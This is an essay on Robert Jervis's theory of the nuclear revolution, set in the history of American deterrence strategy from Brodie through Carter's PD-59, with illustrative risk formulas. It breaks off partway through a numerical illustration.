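# Robert Jervis's The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution: its argument, its evidence and its standing

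## Nuclear deterrence and American strategy, 1946–1980

The American political scientist Robert Jervis (1940–2021) argued, chiefly in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), that when two states can destroy each other no matter who strikes first, neither can win a war against the other or gain much from having a larger arsenal. He had used the same reasoning in *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy* (1984) to argue against American plans for fighting a nuclear war.

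The argument Jervis joined began in the year after Hiroshima. In *Implications for Military Policy*, the strategist Bernard Brodie (1946) wrote that the military had so far existed chiefly to win wars, but "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them." Brodie was partly answering the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had described atomic bombs as weapons of aggression, surprise and terror. Brodie replied that this was true only if the attacker had no need to fear retaliation. An attacker that did fear it would gain little by destroying the enemy's cities some hours or days before losing its own, and even the winner would suffer worse physical destruction than Germany had just suffered in defeat. Brodie thought a good chance of retaliation, or the belief that there was one, would be enough to deter an attack, and that it would matter little if one side had more bombs.

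Brodie thought the bomb would make aggression more attractive to a state that could use it without fear of retaliation in kind, so its existence alone would not keep the peace. He therefore argued that the first step in any American security program was to guarantee that the country could retaliate after an attack, but he was not confident that it could. Almost the whole executive branch was in Washington, and a single bomb there might throw the country's resistance into confusion.

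### First strike, second strike and mutual assured destruction

A first strike is the opening nuclear attack in a war, and a second strike is the victim's reply with whatever weapons have survived. A state has a *second-strike capability* if it can still retaliate with devastating force after suffering a first strike.

Owning nuclear weapons does not by itself give a country the ability to retaliate after a first strike, though many people in the 1950s wrote as if it did. The British physicist P. M. S. Blackett argued that if strategic air power had abolished global war, the West's urgent problem was to work out how little effort would keep it abolished. Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, quoted Blackett in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) as an example of the complacency he wanted to dispel. Bombers parked on a few known airfields might deter nobody, because an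 enemy could destroy them on the ground. Air & Space Forces Magazine, in its introduction to the essay, summarized the thesis as a rule that a country should base deterrence on the forces it would have left after a first strike rather than on the forces it has before one.

States usually protect their nuclear weapons from attack by hiding them or keeping them moving. An attacker cannot aim at a missile submarine it has not found, and a missile on a truck may have left by the time a warhead arrives. Not many weapons need to survive. The political scientist Charles Glaser, writing in the *Texas National Security Review*'s *Book Review Roundtable* on Jervis's 1989 book, estimates that a retaliator must hit between tens and a few hundred targets to bring down a society. During the Cold War each superpower deployed roughly 10,000 strategic warheads, so an attack that destroyed 98 percent of one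 side's force would have left it with about 200.

*Mutual assured destruction* (MAD) exists when two states both have second-strike capability, meaning each could destroy the other even after being struck first. In Glaser's reading of Jervis, each state must be able to do essentially as much damage in retaliation as it could have done by striking first. Many pairs of nuclear-armed states do not meet this condition. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, but *The Strategic Nuclear Balance During the Cold War*, a university course page, dates MAD from about 1968 and describes 1962 to 1967 as a period of American superiority. Such dates are rough, and scholars still disagree about how secure the Soviet force was.

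MAD also does not determine where a state aims its weapons. *Counterforce* is the targeting of an enemy's military forces, above all its nuclear weapons, rather than its cities. It is appealing because a missile destroyed in its silo cannot be launched. *Damage limitation* refers to efforts to reduce the harm an enemy can do in a nuclear war, whether by destroying its weapons first or by intercepting them. A state in MAD may still plan counterforce attacks, but it cannot count on them to save its own society.

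### The problem of protecting allies

The reasoning so far covers a country defending itself, but the United States had also promised to defend its NATO allies. Threatening retaliation to protect allies as well as one's own territory, known as *extended deterrence*, is much harder to make believable.

According to the lecture notes *Credible Commitments*, the Red Army was far stronger than NATO's conventional forces, so a general war in Europe would almost invariably have forced the United States to use nuclear weapons. Washington had relied on the bomb in Europe from early on. The historian David Holloway recounts that President Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe in July 1948, during the first Berlin crisis, although these aircraft lacked the modifications needed to carry atomic bombs.

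The threat to use nuclear weapons first in defense of an ally was tolerable while the Soviet Union could do little to American territory. Once Soviet forces could reach American cities, a president who carried out that threat to save West Germany would risk the destruction of the United States. Soviet leaders and American allies both had reason to doubt that any president would do it. An opponent could also advance by steps so small that none seemed worth a nuclear war.

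West Berlin was the worst case because it lay about 100 miles inside East Germany, surrounded by Warsaw Pact armies. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had been threatening its western status since late 1958. In a 1961 report on the crisis, the former secretary of state Dean Acheson wrote that the city had ultimately been protected by the fear that interfering with it would bring war between the United States and the Soviet Union. He thought that Soviet leaders no longer fully believed such a war would follow, and that the West would have to win a "test of will" before it could usefully negotiate.

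Nobody had a good answer for what the president should do if Soviet forces destroyed an American division on the autobahn to Berlin. President Kennedy took a paper on the subject by Thomas Schelling, an economist and RAND strategist, to Hyannis Port for the weekend of July 21, 1961. According to the historian Francis Gavin, Schelling thought an early threat of all-out nuclear war was neither wise nor credible. He saw almost as little use in a nuclear battle for the city, which would either pause or escalate into general war. If the United States used nuclear weapons at all, he argued, it should plan for "a war of nerve, of demonstration, and of bargaining" and choose targets for their effect on Soviet leaders, with the destruction of any given target incidental.

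The White House adviser who sent Schelling's paper to Kennedy recommended it warmly. In a *Memorandum for the President* (1961), he complained that the Defense Department's planning still had "a hideous jump" between conventional warfare and one massive blast. McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, wrote on the paper that it had made a "deep impression" on the president.

The paper may not have solved Kennedy's problem. Gavin points out that Soviet commanders might have mistaken a demonstration strike for the start of a general attack, which would have given them a strong incentive to fire their own weapons before losing them. A president who foresaw this would again lean toward either a massive first strike or not using nuclear weapons at all. Kennedy and key White House officials also briefly considered a limited nuclear first strike on Soviet military targets in case the crisis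 turned violent, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified documents. East Germany began building the Berlin Wall in August, and the crisis eased without a war.

### Two accounts of what nuclear threats can do

Schelling had already published the theory behind his Berlin paper. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960, reissued 1980), he observed that a person making a threat usually has to say that he *will* act. Saying that he *may* act admits that he still has a choice, and if carrying out the threat would ruin him too, his opponent can guess that he will choose not to. Schelling's exception was the "threat that leaves something to chance," in which the threatener does not fully control the final decision. Such a threat takes the form "I may or may not, and even I can't be altogether sure."

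The chance arises in a crisis, when both sides put forces on alert and a false alarm, a panicking officer or a misreading of the other side's intentions becomes more likely to start a war that neither government wants. A Soviet leader who was sure that no American president would calmly choose to destroy both countries over Berlin might still hesitate, because the fighting could escape everyone's control. Schelling applied this to the American troops in Europe, which he compared to a row of trip wires rather than the usual single wire that would set off all-out war if the troops were attacked. Any wire in the row might or might not set off the explosion, and the odds of an explosion on a given day grew as the enemy advanced.

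He also gave the idea a simple mathematical form. Suppose an opponent gets 0 by complying with a demand, 1 by defying it and escaping punishment, and −*X* by defying it and suffering punishment. If defiance brings punishment with probability *p*, the opponent does better to comply whenever

(1 − *p*) − *pX* < 0, that is, whenever *p* > 1/(1 + *X*).

The worse the punishment, the smaller the risk needed to deter. If *X* is 19, any risk above one in twenty is enough.

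The threatener has reason to keep the risk near that minimum, because threats can fail. Let *F* be the probability that the opponent defies the threat through misjudgment or bad communication. Let the threatener get 1 if the opponent complies, 0 if it defies and nothing happens, and −*Y* if the punishment falls on both. The threat is then worth (1 − *F*) − *FpY*. If *F* is one in ten and *Y* is 19 (numbers chosen only for illustration), a threat of certain war is worth −1, which is worse than making no threat, while a threat carrying just over one chance in twenty of war is worth about 0.8.

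To create a risk of general war, a government has to do things that leave everyone a little less sure of keeping control, such as widening the area of fighting or introducing new weapons. It cannot create the risk just by announcing it. Schelling remarked that nobody would take much notice of a statement that a country was 2 percent ready for all-out war yesterday and is 7 percent ready today. Contrary to some ordinary military advice, the side losing a limited war may aim to keep the danger of general war moderate but above zero. An opponent who gets away with one challenge has learned little about the next, just as surviving one turn of Russian roulette does not show that the game is safe.

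In a 1965 essay, the political scientist Glenn Snyder argued that stability at the nuclear level could produce instability at lower levels of conflict. If neither side can gain by starting an all-out nuclear war, and both know it, each may feel freer to start a smaller one. This is known as the *stability–instability paradox*. As Glaser notes, it compares a nuclear-armed world in which escalation is likely with one in which escalation is unlikely. It does not imply that nuclear weapons make conventional war more common than it would be without them.

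Snyder's and Schelling's arguments overlap. Schelling credited an earlier monograph by Snyder, from 1959, with the same point that limited war raises the risk of general war. The two arguments differ on how much of that risk remains when both arsenals are secure. If almost none remains, the paradox is a serious problem, and NATO needs either stronger conventional forces or more usable nuclear ones. Jervis later answered the extreme form of the paradox by denying that the risk could ever fall to zero. American officials in the 1970s were less willing to rely on that risk.

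### From limited options to the countervailing strategy

The American nuclear war plan, the Single Integrated Operational Plan, gave presidents a few enormous, rigid attacks to choose from. In January 1974 Richard Nixon signed a directive, NSDM-242, meant to widen the choice, and in April his secretary of defense, James Schlesinger, issued guidance for limited, selective and regional strikes. The National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) explains that the purpose was to make nuclear threats more plausible as well as to give presidents alternatives. Schlesinger also kept the large attacks, one goal of which was moderate damage to facilities making up about 70 percent of the Soviet or Chinese economic base for war.

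In practice the planners changed little. Zbigniew Brzezinski, Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, complained in March 1977 that most of the new options were still massive. He argued for going further, on the grounds that all-out nuclear war became more likely if it was the only kind the United States could fight. Carter's first directive on the subject, that August, set the more modest aim of "essential equivalence". The United States would have forces not inferior to the Soviet Union's and some capacity for limited attacks, but would not seek a disarming first strike.

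Supporters of a larger change feared that Soviet missiles were becoming accurate and numerous enough to destroy most American land-based missiles in their silos. Paul Nitze, a former Pentagon official who had advised Kennedy during the Berlin crisis, made the best-known version of the argument. After such an attack, the president would still have submarines, but their missiles were not accurate enough to destroy Soviet silos and were suited mainly to hitting cities. If he fired them, the Soviets would retaliate against American cities, which the first attack had largely spared. He might therefore give in, and Soviet leaders who expected this might push harder in a crisis without firing anything. Carter took the vulnerability seriously. In September 1979, according to the State Department's *Preface* to its documents on his national security policy, he announced a $33 billion plan to move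 200 new MX missiles among shelters in the western states, so that an attacker could not know which shelters held them.

In 1978 a Pentagon targeting review, led by the former State Department official Leon Sloss for Carter's secretary of defense, Harold Brown, concluded that the Soviets had a "concept of victory, even in nuclear war." On this view, they seriously planned to fight and survive a nuclear war and to emerge with forces able to dominate the postwar world. By this reasoning, the prospect of shared ruin might not be enough to deter them, so the United States should target the military forces, command posts and supporting industry that a Soviet victory would require.

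The evidence for this picture was too weak to support the conclusions drawn from it. Marshall Shulman, the State Department's senior adviser on Soviet affairs, warned in 1980 that officials might be giving Soviet military writing too much weight, and that a Soviet reader of American military writing could easily draw the same alarming conclusion about the United States. The National Security Archive reports that studies since the Cold War suggest he was right, and that the Soviet military leadership had no working definition of victory and thought neither side could win. Carter's advisers were also divided over what deterred Moscow. At a meeting in April 1979, Brzezinski and Secretary of State Cyrus Vance said it was the threat to the Soviet population, but Brown disagreed.

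Brown's view largely prevailed. On July 25, 1980, Carter signed *Presidential Directive/NSC-59* (PD-59), which set out what he called a *countervailing strategy*. Carter (1980) wrote that an adversary considering aggression had to see that "no plausible outcome would represent a victory on any plausible definition of victory." If deterrence failed, the United States had to be capable of "fighting successfully," so that the enemy would fail to achieve its war aims and lose more than it gained. He wanted the same forces to deter nuclear attacks on allies and to help deter conventional ones.

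PD-59 provided for a nuclear war that might last for some time. It called for reconnaissance good enough to find Warsaw Pact armies on the move, so that American forces could strike them with nuclear weapons, check the results and strike again. William Odom, the officer on Brzezinski's staff who did much of the drafting, thought rapid escalation unlikely, because leaders on both sides would see how scarce their weapons were and would not waste them on nonmilitary targets. Schelling assumed nearly the opposite. In his account, threats work because nobody can be sure of controlling a war once it starts, whereas PD-59 depended on a good deal of control. Jervis made the assumption of control one of his main targets.

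Newspapers reported on PD-59 within weeks. Edmund Muskie, who had replaced Vance as secretary of state, learned of the directive from their reports. Herbert Scoville, a former official, objected that less fearsome ways of using nuclear weapons would weaken the inhibition against using them. Jeremy Stone of the Federation of American Scientists asked who would be left to end the war if American missiles had destroyed the Soviet command centers. Carter lost the presidency that November, and in October 1981 Ronald Reagan replaced the directive with his own, which in Odom's judgment kept the general approach of PD-59.

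## The case against counterforce doctrine, 1979–1984

Jervis had been interested in nuclear strategy since his college years, 1958 to 1962, when many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead in missiles. He touched on it in his first two books but did not take it up directly until the late 1970s. In his reply to the roundtable that Gavin introduced, he said he did so because there was a fierce debate over American policy and because his work for the CIA exposed him to official analyses that he thought superficial. *What is Nuclear Superiority?* (Miller, 1980) listed the issues being debated by then: Brown's warnings that Soviet missiles could destroy the American land-based force, the SALT II arms control treaty, which was stalled in the Senate, and the emphasis on counterforce in PD-59.

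Jervis's *Why Nuclear Superiority Doesn't Matter* appeared in the *Political Science Quarterly* in the winter of 1979–80. He defined nuclear superiority as an advantage in the number or quality of weapons that falls short of the ability to disarm the other side. He contrasted supporters of "assured destruction," who held that the United States needed only to be certain it could destroy Soviet cities after absorbing a first strike, with supporters of "flexible response," who wanted forces and plans for many kinds of limited nuclear war. Jervis generally sided with assured destruction.

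Both schools accepted that MAD existed. Schlesinger (1974), in *Strategic Forces*, part of his annual report as secretary of defense, wrote that neither superpower could disarm the other or hope to become able to. He worried that the threat to destroy Soviet cities might not deter a limited attack on military targets that killed few civilians. Americans themselves found it hard to believe that they would carry out the threat, so an opponent might be tempted to try such an attack. Brown, whose Pentagon developed the countervailing strategy, defended it on similar grounds. He argued that strategic nuclear forces could deter "only a relatively narrow range" of threats, and that the United States could be confident of its deterrent only if it could respond "realistically and effectively" to attacks at several levels.

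### What follows from two secure arsenals

Jervis thought this was a misreading of the effects of mutual second-strike capability. One of the four implications he drew from that capability concerns the purpose of fighting. If neither side can protect its cities by winning battles, a government that commits a large army or fires a tactical nuclear weapon gains little from the few miles of ground it may take, but it shows the other side that the war could escalate out of control if it continues. Schelling called this a *competition in risk-taking*, won by the side willing to accept the greater risk of disaster.

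Another implication is that it does not matter who has more nuclear weapons. A larger army once allowed a state to conquer its neighbor and so protect its own people, but a larger nuclear stockpile allows neither. A state deters its adversary by having enough weapons to destroy the adversary's cities, and weapons beyond that number do not add to deterrence.

The *security dilemma* should therefore also weaken. In this dilemma, one country's precautions frighten another because an army big enough to defend a country is usually big enough to invade its neighbor. But two states can have second-strike capability at the same time, and if one then buys more weapons, the other is no less safe and has no need to respond.

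Finally, Jervis held that nuclear war was very unlikely and that the fear of it protected much more than each superpower's own territory. Any major offensive might escalate, and the resulting destruction would be so great that even a very small chance of it was enough to deter a serious encroachment. He made an exception for what he called peripheral areas in Africa and Asia, where the superpowers might still use force.

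Much of the argument depends on this last claim, which is about people more than weapons. Jervis complained that the writings of the flexible response school assumed that leaders calculate finely, subordinates carry out intricate orders and enemies receive the intended message. He wrote that the other school saw this as "a dream world." He also noticed that many who believed the superpowers could fight a limited strategic war thought tactical nuclear weapons too dangerous to use in Europe, because they could too easily set off an all-out war. But he acknowledged that the two schools were divided by beliefs, or perhaps only by "intuitions," and he had no way to prove that his were right.

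### Wars of attrition and demonstration strikes

Jervis argued that Schlesinger and others had failed to distinguish two kinds of nuclear war. In a *war of attrition*, each side tries to wear down the other's nuclear forces while sparing its cities. The number, accuracy and vulnerability of the missiles then matter a great deal, much as the size of armies did before 1945. A *demonstration strike* uses a few weapons to show resolve, meaning a willingness to run risks over the issue at stake. The target might be a military base, a command post, an isolated part of the enemy's nuclear force or even a city. Such a strike inflicts some pain and threatens more. It also shows that the attacker would rather be hurt in return than lose, and it makes uncontrolled escalation more likely. None of this takes many missiles, so comparing the two sides' counterforce strength is useful only if a war of attrition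 is a serious possibility.

He applied the distinction to the case that most worried Washington, a Soviet attack in which 200 missiles carrying 2,000 warheads destroy most of the American land-based missiles. The United States had a little over 1,000 of these, so the Soviets could aim nearly two warheads at each. If they destroyed, say, 900, they would have eliminated four and a half American missiles for each one they fired. Brown thought such an outcome would be dangerous, and wrote that no adversary must be able to see himself "better off after a limited exchange than before it."

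Jervis asked in what sense the Soviets would be better off. Their only worthwhile goals in such a war would be to save their own cities and, if possible, to win the dispute that had started it. American submarines and bombers could still destroy Soviet society. Schlesinger had calculated in 1974 that, even after a worse attack than he thought any adversary could mount, the United States could kill over 30 percent of the Soviet population and wreck more than three-quarters of Soviet industry. The new ratio of missiles would not change that. It would help the Soviets only if it made the Americans back down, and Jervis said that nobody had shown why it should.

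Jervis even suggested that the United States might not fire back. Hitting the remaining Soviet missiles would not save American cities, so the president would give up little by waiting, and an enemy could read the restraint as a sign of high resolve as easily as low resolve. He allowed one exception, a war already under way in Europe, where failing to answer might create or worsen an imbalance on the ground. But Soviet leaders who attacked American nuclear forces during such a war would run a very high risk of losing their own cities.

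A side gains from a war of attrition only near the end, when it has destroyed so much of the other's arsenal that its own society is safe. Until then, the "losing" side can do nearly as much damage as it could before the war, so the "winner" depends on the loser to keep sparing the winner's cities. The loser would have to do so after an attack that had already killed civilians in unprecedented numbers. Soviet leaders would also be risking their country on weapons that nobody had tried under full operational conditions and whose accuracy was estimated from firings on test ranges.

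This is a good answer to part of Nitze's argument that a president left with only submarine missiles might give in. Jervis agreed that the president would be deterred, but pointed out that this was because American cities were vulnerable, and they would be just as vulnerable if the two arsenals were equal. More accurate missiles would give the president more targets without making Soviet retaliation any less terrible. None of this guarantees that the president would stand firm, but Jervis replied that "extra ammunition cannot compensate for weakness in will."

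### Escalation dominance

*Escalation dominance* is the ability to prevail at every level of fighting below all-out nuclear war. In Europe, it would have meant having enough conventional forces to stop a conventional attack and enough tactical nuclear weapons to defeat a tactical nuclear one. Jervis thought escalation dominance was neither necessary nor sufficient for deterrence.

He gave no formula, but a simple one shows why. Suppose an attack is worth *wV* − *rD* to the attacker, where *w* is the chance of winning the battle, *V* the value of the prize, *r* the chance that the fighting leads to all-out war, and *D* the damage such a war would do. Escalation dominance on the defender's side lowers *w*. But if *D* is 1,000 times *V*, even an attack that is certain to win is not worth making once *r* exceeds one in a thousand, so a defender can deter attack without escalation dominance. Nor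 does having it guarantee deterrence, because an attacker who believes that the defender will not dare to resist will put *w* close to 1 and *r* close to 0, however well armed the defender is. Military strength alone would decide the outcome only if *r* really were zero.

One complication is that NATO, if it were losing a conventional war, would have to make the frightening decision to use nuclear weapons first. Jervis answered that the aggressor would still have made the original move and that both sides would share the risk equally, so willingness to run that risk would probably matter more than the burden of going first. He also borrowed Brodie's point that a conventional invasion requires massed troops, which would be an inviting target for NATO's tactical nuclear weapons, and that Soviet commanders could not be confident that NATO would hold its fire.

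Schelling had not gone this far in *Arms and Influence* (1966), where he allowed that military superiority gave some help in a contest of risk. Jervis (1984), in *The Madness beyond MAD*, objected that Schelling offered no argument for this, and quoted a later passage of *Arms and Influence* against it. Schelling wrote there that a squad is as potent as a whole division "in respect of the threats that count" if fighting between them could start a war that neither side intended.

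The risk of any particular move is much harder to judge. Brodie saw no basis for assuming that a conventional battle growing from one division to thirty was less dangerous than the first use of tactical nuclear weapons. Jervis disagreed, and thought most analysts would too, but he admitted that everyone had to rely heavily on intuition. This is a weakness in his position, because leaders who cannot agree on which moves are dangerous may not be frightened by the same ones.

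### The 1984 book

Jervis expanded the article into *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy*. By then his main target was the countervailing strategy, which he thought Reagan had kept in its essentials. He summarized it as the belief that the United States must be able to meet and block Soviet force at any level. He recognized, as other critics did not, that its purpose was to deter wars rather than fight them.

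Jervis called the underlying mistake *conventionalization*, the attempt to understand the nuclear world by "employing the intellectual tools of the prenuclear era." Nina Tannenwald quotes the passage in Gavin's roundtable. Counterforce is the main example. In a conventional war, each enemy division an army destroys is one fewer that can reach the cities it is defending. Destroying even nine-tenths of a large nuclear arsenal gives no such protection if the remainder is enough to ruin the country.

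The book has six chapters. Jervis begins with the nuclear revolution and strategists' attempts to escape it, then spends two chapters on the countervailing strategy, covering intermediate-range nuclear forces in Europe, Soviet doctrine, the vulnerability of land-based missiles and whether a nuclear war could stay limited. In the fifth chapter he contrasts escalation dominance with competition in risk-taking, and in the last he discusses the stability–instability paradox, answers objections and offers guidelines for policy.

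In 1979 Jervis pointed out some contradictions in counterforce doctrine. Its supporters wanted a new, more accurate American missile to make a Soviet attack less likely, but its accuracy would threaten Soviet missiles and give Moscow a reason to fire first in a crisis. They also told Americans to take Soviet military doctrine seriously, and that doctrine stressed preemption and denied that nuclear wars could be limited. Yet some supporters proposed to defend Europe by firing part of the American force at Soviet weapons, trusting the Soviets to accept the attack without striking American cities.

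Cornell University Press, the publisher, describes Jervis as insisting that escalation would be almost inevitable in any nuclear exchange. The argument of the 1979 article depends only on the risk of escalation being too large for a sensible leader to accept. If escalation were certain, a country that launched a demonstration strike would be ensuring its own destruction.

### Objections and replies

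Schlesinger had raised the most awkward objection to Jervis's argument before Jervis made it. In the Department of Defense's annual report of March 1974, he complained that critics of limited options "cannot have the argument both ways." If the nuclear balance was robust and large inequalities were tolerable, his changes could neither upset it nor start an arms race. If inequalities did matter, the critics should say how the United States should respond to the Soviet buildup.

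Jervis replied that weapons cost money and that a government has to judge which dangers are plausible enough to pay for. He conceded that there were no strong, direct links between defense budgets and the level of superpower conflict, though he thought it hard to keep military and political rivalry entirely apart. His main argument was that preparing for limited nuclear wars makes them more likely. If Soviet leaders already believed that such wars could be controlled, American agreement would encourage them, and if they did not, the Americans might eventually persuade them that they could. Schlesinger himself had acknowledged that his doctrine might increase the chance of limited strikes.

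This reply is a stronger argument against counterforce doctrine than against the weapons themselves. It gives officials a reason not to talk as though they could control a nuclear war, but it does not show that an extra hundred missiles would do harm if nobody believed they could be used to control one. In the roundtable, Jervis admitted that he had not given the problem his full attention.

*Schlesinger's Limited Nuclear Options*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports a consensus that Schlesinger's options strengthened deterrence by making American threats more credible. This is hard to test because no Soviet leader launched the kind of limited attack Schlesinger had in mind, and Jervis would have expected the same restraint without the options. Balzer (2024) argues that MAD has neither produced a community of like-minded nuclear powers nor removed the need to compete for advantage, and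 that American strategy should be based on how adversaries think.

Many of Jervis's opponents said that Soviet leaders did not accept MAD. He agreed that Soviet military writing differed from American strategic thought, but he thought any officers whose job was to protect a society and win wars would be expected to write that way. American generals wrote much the same way when civilians left them alone. Moscow might be buying more arms than deterrence required in order to insure itself, and people who buy a lot of car insurance do not usually plan to drive recklessly. He found very little evidence that Soviet leaders expected counterforce strength to help them coerce the West.

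Jervis argued that even a Soviet belief in wars of attrition would not settle the matter, because it takes two sides to fight one. If the United States convincingly denied that such a war could stay limited, the Soviets could not safely start it. He noted that American officials had taken similar Soviet denials seriously when Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, and later Schlesinger were promoting their own doctrines.

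There was also a political objection. Schlesinger warned in the 1974 report that Soviet leaders might mistake a lead in visible measures, such as numbers of missiles, for a diplomatic advantage and take more risks. They might recognize the error only in a crisis, when it could be too late. He also wanted allied observers to see the two forces as equal. Jervis answered that European and Third World leaders seemed to pay little attention to the details and got most of what they knew about the balance from the United States. He thought Washington could more easily persuade them that the differences were meaningless than that they mattered. If Washington also convinced Soviet leaders that it saw no meaningful difference, they would have no reason to expect the United States to retreat.

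This seems to be the weakest of his replies. It requires the American government to give a consistent message, but Brown and Schlesinger were telling the world that the balance did matter. It also fits awkwardly with Jervis's own theory, which rests mainly on how each side perceives the other's resolve. If enough people believe that missile counts indicate resolve, a government cannot safely ignore the counts, even though the belief is mistaken.

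Jervis thought the United States would not do badly in a contest of resolve, even so soon after Vietnam. Few other countries had fallen to communism after April 1975, and other governments may have been more impressed by how much the Americans had spent on an unimportant country than by their finally leaving it. He also thought that resolve depended on the issue more than on a country's general character, and that a state defending what it already has usually cares more than the state trying to take it.

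### The limited options Jervis accepted

Jervis did not want to leave the president with a choice between surrender and destroying Soviet cities. Relying on assured destruction alone "may be too dangerous," he wrote in 1979, because accidents and miscalculations could still happen, especially in a crisis that began in a third country. He was willing to keep the limited nuclear options the United States already had as insurance, provided they were meant for demonstrations. Keeping them for that purpose would not require the United States to match Soviet forces on any of the standard measures.

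Jervis wanted officials to say little about these options and to consider them only for the most dire emergency. The other side may mistake a demonstration strike for the start of a general attack, a danger Gavin found in Schelling's Berlin paper. Jervis saw some of that danger as the purpose of such a strike, but he feared that too much discussion would persuade leaders that they could manage it.

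Jervis did not think his policy was sure to work. Japan's leaders attacked the United States in 1941 knowing that they could not win an all-out war. They thought the alternative was to lose their country's "very existence," and they expected the Americans to concede East Asia rather than fight a long and costly war. Soviet leaders might one day make a similar mistake about a limited nuclear war. Jervis thought they would be more cautious because the penalty for being wrong would be much greater, but he did not believe building more weapons could remove the danger.

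## The 1989 book: what follows when neither side can win

By the late 1980s Jervis had moved from criticizing American doctrine to explaining how nuclear weapons had changed international politics. *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* combined essays he had written since the 1984 book with some new chapters. Its second sentence states the premise: "No one can win an all-out nuclear war." As Brendan Green points out in *The Revolution that Failed* (2020), Jervis immediately admitted that people could dispute this. But Jervis thought it was correct and that few had worked out its implications.

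In *The Political Effects of Nuclear Weapons*, a 1988 article that covers some of the same ground as the book, Jervis considered two definitions of winning a war. In the ordinary sense, a country wins if it comes out of the war better off than it went in. Britain and France did not win the Second World War in that sense, yet they were right to fight, because a Nazi victory would have been worse. Jervis therefore used a less demanding test, under which a country wins if fighting leaves it better off than making the concessions that would have avoided the war. Britain and France met that test, but neither superpower could have met it after an all-out nuclear war, because nothing they were quarreling over was worth as much to either as its own society.

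American officials often used a different standard: whether the United States would end up less damaged than the Soviet Union. In 1968 Harold Brown, then secretary of the Air Force, worried that Soviet leaders might not be deterred if they expected their country to recover several times faster than the United States. A secret White House memorandum of 1972 asked for forces that would leave the United States in noticeably better shape than its enemy. But a country could suffer less damage than its enemy and still regret having fought. Jervis called this standard "remarkably apolitical" because it leaves out what the war was about.

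### "MAD is a fact, not a policy"

Jervis argues in his third chapter that "MAD is a fact, not a policy." A government can change its targets and war plans, but its own cities stay exposed for as long as the enemy can retaliate. He was answering the many critics who wrote about MAD as a strategy that Washington had chosen and could drop.

Jervis distinguished four ideas that shared the name MAD, and the historian Lawrence Freedman sets them out in Gavin's roundtable. MAD-1 is a policy of threatening "unacceptable" damage with a single all-or-nothing attack, which Jervis considered a caricature of actual US planning. MAD-2 is a warning that governments may try to limit a nuclear war and fail, because equipment breaks or people panic. MAD-3 is the conclusion that, because of this danger, nuclear weapons can deter only other nuclear weapons, so NATO would need conventional forces to deter a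 conventional attack. Jervis rejected that conclusion and offered MAD-4, in which the danger of losing control restrains leaders long before anyone fires a nuclear weapon.

The disagreement between MAD-3 and MAD-4 is about how seriously to take the stability–instability paradox. In the extreme form of the paradox, a nuclear stalemate cancels out the two arsenals, and lesser conflicts are fought as if the weapons did not exist. Robert McNamara came close to this in 1983, when he wrote that the only purpose of strategic nuclear forces was to deter the other side from using its own first. Jervis (1989), in *Le débat sur les notions de dissuasion et de sécurité*, replied that McNamara would be right if everything were certain and actions always had their intended results. If Soviet leaders saw one chance in twenty that an attack on Western Europe would lead to nuclear war, they would not attack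 unless they thought their own security was at stake.

This answer to the extreme version seems right. Even when neither side has any reason to shoot first, one might launch a limited strike on purpose or a few missiles by accident, so the risk never reaches zero. But in Gavin's roundtable Jervis accepted an uncomfortable consequence of this answer, that the possibility of inadvertent war was "not a bug, but a necessary feature" of protecting allies. If the two arsenals were so stable that nobody feared an accident, they would protect Berlin less well.

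Glaser agrees with the basic reply but thinks Jervis overstated it by writing that the ability to block a local attack was "neither necessary nor terribly helpful." A defender cannot know how much risk the attacker perceives, and if the attacker perceives very little, a decent army is worth having.

### Four consequences

The claim that nuclear superiority has no military use carries over from Jervis's earlier work. The 1989 book adds a reason to expect this condition to last. Jervis thought a shield capable of protecting a whole society was "impossible in this century if not forever," and that neither superpower would let the other gain what looked like a decisive advantage. He judged nuclear weapons cheap enough, and the American technological lead small enough, for the Soviet Union to keep up where it mattered. The rest of the theory depends on these judgments about engineering and money.

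War between great powers also becomes irrational. Before 1945 a state was deterred mainly by the likelihood of defeat. Now, in a sentence quoted by Kirkus Reviews (1989), restraint comes from "the prospect of fighting the war rather than the possibility of losing it." Jervis still thought war was possible. A government may rationally start a war it expects to lose if it thinks not fighting would be worse. Leaders may also be irrational, or lose control of forces they never meant to use.

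Jervis described two ways in which a small conflict could escalate beyond what anyone intended. Each side may match or exceed the other's last move until the damage far outweighs what was originally in dispute, or leaders may lose control of events. He thought leaders feared the second more. The first can happen even if no one is foolish. *Robert Jervis* (Krepon, 2012) reproduces a passage in which each government believes that a little more pain will make the other give in, and the two destroy each other piecemeal. Losses already suffered make it harder to stop, because people hate to have suffered for nothing and because a state that retreats after fighting usually harms its reputation more than one that never contested the issue. Expecting war can also help cause it.

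The status quo becomes easier to defend, for reasons that have little to do with weapons. A defender will probably care more about keeping what it has than a challenger cares about taking it, and the challenger has to start the crisis. Even a modest demand makes the defender wonder what the challenger will ask for next, which gives the defender another reason to resist. Jervis added that the United States and the Soviet Union each already had what mattered most to them.

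Some of this depends on both sides agreeing about what the status quo is. Because of the security dilemma, each government may sincerely believe that it is the defender. Jervis also expected trouble from countries that find their situation intolerable, since people in that position feel psychological pressure to believe they can change it. He therefore disagreed with Kenneth Waltz, the theorist most optimistic about the spread of nuclear weapons, and doubted that strongly dissatisfied countries would repeat the Soviet-American pattern if they acquired such weapons.

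When neither side can win, crises become contests of resolve, and what each side believes about the other's resolve matters as much as the resolve itself. Jervis gave a chapter to the symbolic side of nuclear politics, where a weapon may matter only because people think it does. He thought governments had some freedom to decide what counted as a test of their resolve. One of his examples is a Russian ambassador to the eighteenth-century Polish court who learned that the king meant to speak to the pope's envoy first. The ambassador arrived late to avoid either losing face by accepting this or starting a quarrel with the Vatican by protesting.

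### An illustration with numbers

A simple calculation, which is not Jervis's own, shows how far these claims support one another. Suppose giving way in a crisis is worth 0 to a state, prevailing is worth *v*, and a nuclear disaster costs it *D*. Suppose also that its opponent will back down if it stands firm and disaster does not come first. If *r* is the risk of disaster, the state does better to stand firm when

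(1 − *r*)*v* − *rD* > 0, that is, when *r* < *v*/(*v* + *D*).

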